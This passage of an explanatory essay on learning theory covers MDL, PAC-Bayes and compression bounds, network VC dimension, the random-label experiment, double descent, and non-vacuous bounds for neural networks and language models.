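Vapnik saw a weakness in MDL when functions have continuous parameters. MDL needs a finite list of functions that approximates the class well, and a good list can be extremely hard to construct. His example is a set of linear functions with about 10¹³ coordinates, whose norm is so limited that the VC dimension is only between 100 and 1,000. SRM can use that dimension directly, but MDL would need a correspondingly short list, and there is no obvious way to write one down. Wilson points out that a computer stores weights with finite precision,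 so any class it can implement is finite. Finite precision makes the weighted bound valid for neural networks, but it does not provide the short descriptions that would make the bound useful.

### Solomonoff's prior and the choice of language

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every function a computer can calculate. In its simplest form, the weight of f is 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. No algorithm can calculate K(f) in general, but the length of any program that computes f, such as a compressed file together with the code that reads it, is an upper limit on K(f) and therefore gives a valid bound on the risk. Wilson uses the file size of a trained model in this way, taking the network's architecture as given and not counting its description.

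The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but by the invariance theorem, the lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Wilson expects such a translator to take kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of data but not beside smaller samples. Suppose a function takes 8,000 bits in one language and 88,000 in another because of a 10-kilobyte translator. With a million cases, the bound on the gap rises from 0.05 to 0.17. With 10,000 cases, both bounds are useless.

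One can also design a language that describes any chosen function in one bit. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* therefore argues that the bound favours functions with short descriptions in whatever language someone chose before seeing the data, not functions that are simple in themselves. Whether this justifies a preference for simplicity is part of the dispute over Occam's razor.

### PAC-Bayes

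The weighted bound covers one function at a time and fails for continuous weights, because a prior density gives any single setting a probability of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, apply to a distribution Q over functions instead. To classify a new case, the learner draws a function from Q. In place of ln(1/P(f)), the bound contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior,

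KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(f) ln(Q(f)/P(f)),

with an integral instead of the sum for continuous weights. In a common form, with probability at least 1 − δ, all distributions Q satisfy

E_Q[R(f)] ≤ E_Q[R_emp(f)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

The proof uses a general inequality: for any function g,

E_Q[g(f)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^(g(f))].

Let g(f) = 2n(R(f) − R_emp(f))². For a fixed f, the average of e^(g(f)) over samples is at most 2√n. The prior P does not depend on the sample, so the average of E_P[e^(g(f))] over samples is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, E_P[e^(g(f))] exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. When it does not, the average of g(f) under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

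If Q puts all its weight on one function, the divergence is ln(1/P(f)), and the bound is almost the same as the weighted one. Spreading Q over many good functions lowers the bound. If 2³⁰⁰⁰ functions with 8,000-bit descriptions fit the data about equally well and Q gives them equal weight, the divergence is the same as for a single function with a 5,000-bit description, and the gap for a million cases falls from 0.053 to 0.042.

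A continuous weight adds more to the divergence the more precisely it must be set. Suppose the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and Q centres the weight on 0.5. If the weight can vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 without harming the fit, it adds 0.64 bits. If the standard deviation must be as small as 0.001, it adds 9.4 bits. A weight that does not affect the predictions can keep its prior distribution and adds nothing, so the bound need not grow with the number of weights.

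Q can be any distribution, including the Bayesian posterior. The Q that minimises a weighted sum of the average training error and the divergence gives each function f a weight proportional to P(f)e^(−λk), where k is the number of training errors f makes. The posterior in the threshold-rule example has this form with λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which comes from the assumed noise. Minimising the PAC-Bayes bound instead sets λ to four times the square-root term, or 0.2 if that term is 0.05. Each training error then counts for less than in the Bayesian calculation.

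### When the model is wrong

This difference can matter even with unlimited data. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* constructs a problem on which MDL and Bayesian classification never approach the risk of the best function in the class.

The class is an infinite list of functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, each of which reads its own yes-or-no feature of the input and returns it as the label. The true labels are coin tosses, and 60 per cent of cases are hard. On easy cases, every feature except the one f₀ reads equals the label. On hard cases, each of these other features is an independent coin toss. Every function other than f₀ therefore has a risk of 0.3. f₀ is wrong only 20 per cent of the time, so it is the best function in the class.

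A sample of 1,000 cases contains about 600 hard ones. Any given function other than f₀ gets them all right with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, but the list is infinite, and one of roughly the first 2⁶⁰⁰ functions will probably do so. Describing that function takes a little over 600 bits under a prior whose weights fall slowly along the list. The table compares that function with f₀, which has a prior weight of one half. The weighted bound uses δ = 1/n.

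| | f₀ | Function that fits by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Training errors | 200 | 0 |
| Total description in bits | 718 | a little over 600 |
| Weighted bound on the risk | 0.26 | 0.46 |

MDL chooses the lucky function. More data does not help, because both descriptions grow in proportion to n, at about 0.72 bits per case for f₀ and 0.6 for the lucky function. The learner that minimises the weighted bound chooses f₀, and Grünwald and Langford prove that this learner's risk approaches the best in the class for any prior that gives every function some weight. By choosing the share of hard cases, they can bring the risk of MDL's choice arbitrarily close to 0.36 when the best risk is 0.2. The result also holds for the function with the largest posterior weight and for the full Bayesian vote, with a slight change to the hard cases.

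The result is consistent with the optimality of Bayesian prediction on average, because that optimality assumes a correct model and the model here is wrong. It assumes that the best function errs with the same probability at every input and that no other feature helps to predict the label. In the example, the other features all agree on easy cases and so reveal the label. If the model were true, the posterior would concentrate on the right function.

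The result also requires a class of infinite VC dimension and a prior that falls slowly. If the VC dimension is finite, the posterior concentrates on the best function even when the model is wrong. If the prior weight of the k-th function falls like 1/k² instead of roughly 1/k, the construction no longer works for a best risk of 0.2, though it still works for 0.05.

A Bayesian could object that the method was never meant for wrong models. Grünwald and Langford answer that people routinely use it with wrong models in classification, because they seldom know how the noise arises. Enlarging the model to include all mixtures of its distributions would make the posterior converge, but possibly to a distribution that classifies worse than f₀. They concede that their way of turning classifiers into probability models is standard for functions with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks, but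 less so for functions that return only 0 or 1. Users of decision trees, for instance, usually allow a different noise rate in each leaf, which avoids the wrong model but requires a much larger one. Grünwald and Langford left open whether the result extends to real-valued functions.

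## Neural networks that can fit random labels

Grünwald and Langford's example requires a class so rich that some function in it fits the noise by luck. Neural networks are this rich, since networks that classify photographs well can also fit tens of thousands of random labels without a mistake. The VC bounds therefore cannot explain why these networks do well on real labels, and researchers disagree about whether other bounds can.

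### The VC dimension of a network

Most networks use ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let d be the largest VC dimension of any such network with W weights in L layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that

c W L log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C W L log W

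for some constants c and C. For the same number of weights, deeper networks can therefore have a larger VC dimension. With units that output only 0 or 1, depth makes no difference and d is of order W log W.

The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many labels as binary digits. In the construction behind the lower limit, each input encodes a pair (j, i), and the network outputs the i-th binary digit of its j-th stored weight. The digits can be chosen to give the inputs any labels. With 10,000 stored weights of 20 digits each, the network has 10,642 weights in total and shatters 200,000 inputs. It needs 103 layers because it uses five layers to read each additional digit.

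The results for Transformers, the networks used in language models, are more recent. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, proved that d is at most of order W L log(TW), where T is the length of the input, and gave a nearly matching lower limit. The input length has little effect on this upper limit. With four billion weights, going from a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) to a million raises log(TW) by only 24 per cent. The theorem assumes hard attention, in which each position looks only at the positions that match it best. Real Transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, proved that d for softmax Transformers is finite and at most of order T⁴ for a fixed architecture, while some architectures reach order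 T.

These dimensions are far too large for the classical bounds to be useful. A small version of Inception, an image network, has 1,649,402 weights. Even if d were only this large and the network made no training errors on a task with two labels, Vapnik's bound would fall below one half only with about 72 million training images. Researchers trained the network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images.

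### The random-label experiment

The network's real capacity might be much smaller, because training reaches only some of the functions that the weights can express. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard networks once on the real labels and once on random labels. The table shows their accuracy without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

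| Network and data | Real labels, training | Real labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Test accuracy on random labels was no better than guessing, since the labels were unrelated to the images. The researchers kept the same training settings for random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and did so sooner than they fitted real images with random labels. When only some of the labels were random, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

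Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with two layers and 2n + k weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs with k coordinates. The network first projects the inputs onto a line, giving each a different number. One unit for each input then switches on just before that input's position. One can set the output weights from left to right, choosing each so that the network fits the label at that unit's input, because units further to the right are still off there. For 50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, 102,352 weights are enough.

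### Which explanations the experiment rules out

The two runs differ only in their labels, so any quantity computed without the labels has the same value in both. On random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of 0.90 between its training and test error, so a valid bound on this gap that ignores the labels must be at least about 0.90. The same bound applies to the network trained on real labels, where it is too loose to be useful because the gap is 0.14.

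The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both measure the capacity of a class of functions F. Rademacher complexity measures how well F can match random signs on the training inputs. It equals 1 for a class that can match them all, so the bound R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + Rad(F) + … allows a risk of 1 even for a function with no training errors. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity. It used ten or more labels instead of two signs, but Zhang and colleagues expect a value close to 1 for related two-label problems.

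Uniform stability fails for a similar reason. It requires that replacing one training case have little effect on the loss, for every sample and every input. A uniformly stable algorithm therefore has a small gap between training and test error even when the labels are random. The networks had a gap of 0.90 on random labels, so gradient descent run for many passes over the data is not uniformly stable. This argument does not apply to weaker definitions that depend on the data, but those are hard to use.

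The result also undermines the idea that gradient descent can reach only a simple subset of F, since gradient descent found the functions that fit random labels. Explicit regularisation does not explain the results either. Randomly cropping the training images and adding weight decay raised the test accuracy of the small Inception network only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet regularisation mattered more, raising accuracy from 59.80 to 77.84 per cent, but a network with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training) still fitted 91 per cent of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

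The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the function that training finds, such as its margin, the size of its weights or the length of its description. It also does not contradict the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution. Networks can still learn well from the distributions that occur in practice.

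### When uniform convergence fails even for the functions training finds

A natural next step is to require uniform convergence only over the functions the algorithm returns on typical samples from the real task. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that even this restricted form can give a vacuous bound for a learner whose risk is almost zero. Their main example is a linear classifier.

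Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to its label y (−1 or +1), and 10,000 noise coordinates, which are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 0.02. The learner takes 100 training cases, sets w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, as one step of gradient descent from zero would, and predicts the sign of w·x. On a new case, the informative coordinate contributes 100 to y(w·x), and the noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. An error occurs only if the noise falls at least five standard deviations below its mean, so the risk is about 3 in 10 million.

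Suppose the sign of every noise coordinate in the training sample is reversed, while the labels and the informative coordinates stay the same. The learned w contains each training case's own noise, whose squared length is about 200, so y(w·x) becomes about 100 − 200 = −100, and the function gets all 100 altered cases wrong. The altered sample is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound for typical samples must cover both samples and the functions learned from both, so it must cover this function on the altered sample, where its empirical risk is 1 while its risk is almost 0. Even the tightest such bound is therefore close to 1.

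Nagarajan and Kolter also found that as the training set grew, the test error fell, but some published bounds based on the size of a network's weights rose because the weights grew.

One reply is that the training error in the example is above the true error, which is harmless, and that Vapnik's key theorem requires only that the true error not be far above the training error. This one-sided uniform convergence does hold here, but only because every function the learner typically returns has a tiny true error, which is what the bound was supposed to show.

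In 2020, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro proposed a more useful restriction. For noisy linear regression, they bounded the risk only of functions that fit the sample exactly and have small weights. This excludes the troublesome pair, because the function does not fit the altered sample. They argued that this restriction is enough to explain why exact fitting works in their setting. The 1964 theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis was likewise restricted to rules without training errors. Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy suggested comparing the learned function with a simpler one for which uniform convergence holds. In the example, deleting the noise part of w leaves a single fixed rule, and one can show that the deletion hardly ever changes an answer on new cases. Both approaches keep uniform convergence as a step in a proof, but neither gives a useful numerical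 bound for large networks.

Suppose labels are so noisy that no rule has a risk below 0.17, as in the three-input example at the start. A function that fits its training labels exactly then has a gap of at least 0.17 between its risk and its empirical risk, however large n is, and no valid bound on the gap can be smaller. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that such bounds cannot account for good prediction by functions that fit noisy data. A constant bound of 0.17 would still show that the function predicts better than guessing, but not that the learner improves with more data.

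### Double descent in a linear model

Fitting noise exactly sometimes does little harm, and in a linear model one can calculate when. Let y = 2s + noise, where the feature s and the noise are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner has 100 training cases. Besides s, it can use m weak features unrelated to y, each normal with variance 1/m. It fits the weights w by least squares. With 100 or more weights, it can fit every training value exactly, and it picks the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖. As Zhang and colleagues point out, gradient descent from zero finds the same fit, because each step adds a multiple of a training input to w.

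| Features used | Average squared error on new cases |
|---|---|
| None (always predict 0) | 5.00 |
| s alone | 1.01 |
| s and 50 weak features | 2.06 |
| s and 90 weak features | 12.4 |
| s and 98 to 100 weak features | no finite average |
| s and 110 weak features | about 11 |
| s and 200 weak features | 2.0 |
| s and 1,000 weak features | 1.12 |
| s and 10,000 weak features | 1.02 |

No method can get the error below 1, the variance of the noise. The error falls, rises without limit as the number of weights approaches the number of cases, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019 and found it in neural networks, decision trees and other methods, though Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

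With about 100 weights there is only one exact fit, or very few, and reproducing the noise takes huge weights. With 10,000 weak features, the weak parts of different training cases are almost perpendicular, so the learner can remove the error on each training case by adding a little of that case's weak part to w. The weak part of a new case is almost perpendicular to all of these, so the additions barely change its prediction. The extra error is about n/m (here 0.01) times the noise variance. This is called benign overfitting, though Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the term benign interpolation.

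Interpolation does harm when the number of weak directions is close to n, as in the middle of the table, or when the total variance of the weak features is too large. If 100,000 weak features have variances that add up to 100 instead of 1, the exact fit with the smallest norm attributes half of the signal to them, the weight on s shrinks from 2 to about 1, and the error doubles to about 2. In 2020, Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler proved general conditions under which interpolation does little harm in linear regression. There must be many more low-variance directions than cases, but their total variance must be small compared with n. In low dimensions there are too few directions to spread the noise across. For instance, the learner that copies the nearest training label keeps a risk of 0.18 where the best possible is 0.10.

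In this example the second descent never beats the model that uses s alone, because the extra features contain no information about y. Large networks can do better than small ones partly because some of the additional functions are useful. The number of weights is also a poor choice for the horizontal axis. In 2023 Alicia Curth and colleagues found that, for several older methods, the curve becomes an ordinary U when plotted against the effective number of parameters. They did not study deep networks.

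The size of the weights does not reliably predict test error either. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a kernel method and no regularisation, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error halved to 0.6 per cent, although the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

### Do older frameworks already explain this?

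Wilson argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because a flexible class of functions with a soft inductive bias is enough to produce benign interpolation. For example, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on high-order terms describes simple and complicated curves reasonably well, and it can also fit pure noise exactly.

In his closest parallel to the random-label experiment, which follows his 2020 work with Pavel Izmailov, he fits a Gaussian process to CIFAR-10 with a growing share of altered labels. The training error stays at zero and the test error rises steadily, as it did for the networks. The marginal likelihood, which corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, falls. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that a good measure of generalisation should distinguish real labels from random ones. PAC-Bayes bounds can do this because they depend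 on the function found and not only on the class.

Wilson also doubts that gradient descent is the main source of the preference for simple functions. Researchers have matched gradient descent's results fairly closely by drawing random weights until a network fit the data. He suggests that in larger networks, weights that fit the data and predict well take up more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search is likely to find them.

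Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this account applies "simple" to an individual function with a small norm or a short description, whereas Vapnik's theory applies it to a class of functions. They know of no theorem for individual functions comparable to the VC bounds for classes. They accept that compression bounds are valid, but point out that these are tight only if the functions that fit the data also have short descriptions under the chosen prior. Whether they do depends on the data, and calling this Occam's razor does not explain it. They suggest that the world may be simple in the relevant sense, or that people may collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, but they endorse neither explanation.

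The bounds also describe benign interpolation less well than Wilson suggests when labels are noisy. Suppose someone flips a random fifth of the labels in a two-label problem. Specifying which labels were flipped takes about 0.72 bits per case, so a function that fits all the labels almost always needs a description at least that long. The weighted bound on the gap is then about 0.50, whatever the sample size. A sharper form for functions without training errors gives a risk of 0.39, but an interpolating learner can approach the Bayes risk of 0.20. The bound rises with the noise, as it should, but it cannot show that the overfitting is benign.

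Wilson's case is strongest for clean data. There, a compression bound turns the question of why a huge network predicts well into the question of why a short description fits the data, an easier question to investigate. He still regards networks as unusual in some ways, and singles out their ability to learn their own measure of similarity.

### Bounds with numbers

A few bounds on the error of neural networks are lower than the error rate of guessing, and the table shows three of them. The row with random labels is a check on the first bound.

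| Model | Data | Bound | Measured | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, about 470,000 weights | 55,000 MNIST digits in two groups | 16.1% error | 3.4% error | A copy with random noise in its weights |
| The same, random labels | The same images | above 100% | 50.3% error | The same |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Web text | 12.1 bits per token | 4 to 5 bits for the ordinary network | A compressed version |
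| Qwen3.5-4B with a small update | 2,544,390 database questions | 44% error | 36% error | A distilled and rounded copy |

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the MNIST result in 2017 by PAC-Bayes. Their prior is a normal distribution centred on the network's random starting weights. After training, they looked for a normal distribution over weights that kept the training error low without moving far from the prior. The bound covers a network that draws its weights from this distribution every time it classifies an image. This noisy network has a training error of 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the original network. The original's test error, 1.8 per cent, is also lower than the noisy network's. The divergence from the prior is about 5,100, or less than 0.1 per training case. With random labels it rises to about 201,000, and the bound becomes vacuous. Since the same method separates the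 two cases, it provides some explanation, namely that the weights are free to vary when the labels are real but not when they are random.

Wilson cites a 2022 paper by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that gave a bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights. They got the prior for this bound by training on part of the data. With a prior chosen before seeing the data, their bound was about 58 per cent, which is lower than the 90 per cent error of guessing but far above the network's actual error.

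Lotfi and colleagues then trained the language model GPT-2 on web text, allowing its weights to change only within a small, randomly chosen set of directions. They rounded the resulting numbers and counted the bits needed to describe them. This gave an upper bound of 12.1 bits per token on the compressed model's loss on new text. Giving every token equal probability yields a loss of 15.6, so the bound proves that the model has learned something that helps it predict new text. The bound is still far from the ordinary model's performance. Later work extended such bounds to models with billions of weights.

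Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study language models trained by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer by drawing tokens at random, so its reward on a given problem varies. The proof represents this randomness with noise variables that do not depend on the model. Once the noise is fixed, the model's answer is a function of the problem, and the weighted bound applies.

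They train Qwen3.5, a language model with four billion weights, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries, producing a strong "teacher" for each subject. They then train a "student" to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For the database questions, the update takes 7,987 bits, about one kilobyte. The student answered 64 per cent of a sample of 4,096 questions correctly, compared with 4 per cent for the untrained model, and the bound guarantees at least 56 per cent. In all four subjects, the guarantee was 6 to 11 points below the student's accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the untrained model. Students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy.

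The bound does not cover the teacher, which would take far more bits to describe. It also counts no bits for the four billion starting weights. This is valid only if those weights do not depend on the training problems, but the problems were already public when Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, so its earlier training may have included some of them.

All these bounds give weaker guarantees of accuracy than an ordinary test. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing a model on 4,096 problems kept out of training would certify its accuracy to within 0.02, and this would work for the teacher too. The compression bounds also give a reason for the accuracy. A kilobyte cannot store the answers to 2.5 million questions, so the update must contain something that applies to many of them, though the bounds do not explain why a kilobyte was enough.

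### Vapnik's dispute with deep learning

In 1999 Vapnik worried that neural networks had poor local minima, but these have turned out to be a minor problem for large networks. Zhang and colleagues reached zero training error even on random labels, and Wilson reports that networks trained from different starting points can usually be joined by a path of weights along which the training loss stays close to zero. Vapnik later objected instead that deep learning is a heuristic and that learning does not need big data.

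The word "heuristic" is fair in one respect, since no theorem lets a designer predict which architecture will do well on a given problem or how well, and the bounds above are computed after training. But networks can perform well without such a theorem. They overtook support vector machines, which had the better theory, and Transformers now handle images, speech and text. Wilson notes that a language model trained only to continue text can forecast time series about as well as models built for that purpose, without further training. Vapnik's alternative, statistical invariants, has not produced comparable results.

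The claim about data is harder to judge. Vapnik's best result with predicates on MNIST was an error of 2.8 per cent from 1,000 images. Antti Rasmus and colleagues had already reached 1.06 per cent in 2015 with only 100 labelled digits, but their network also trained on the rest of the 60,000 training images without their labels.

Large language models show the same division. The Qwen teacher for database questions learned from at most 12,800 of the 2.5 million available problems, and Zhu and colleagues trained the student on at most another 12,800. As Vapnik says, a learner with enough prior knowledge can do well with little new data. He expected that knowledge to be a few predicates chosen by an intelligent person. The networks acquired theirs from enormous amounts of text, and nobody has yet found a set of predicates that could replace that knowledge.
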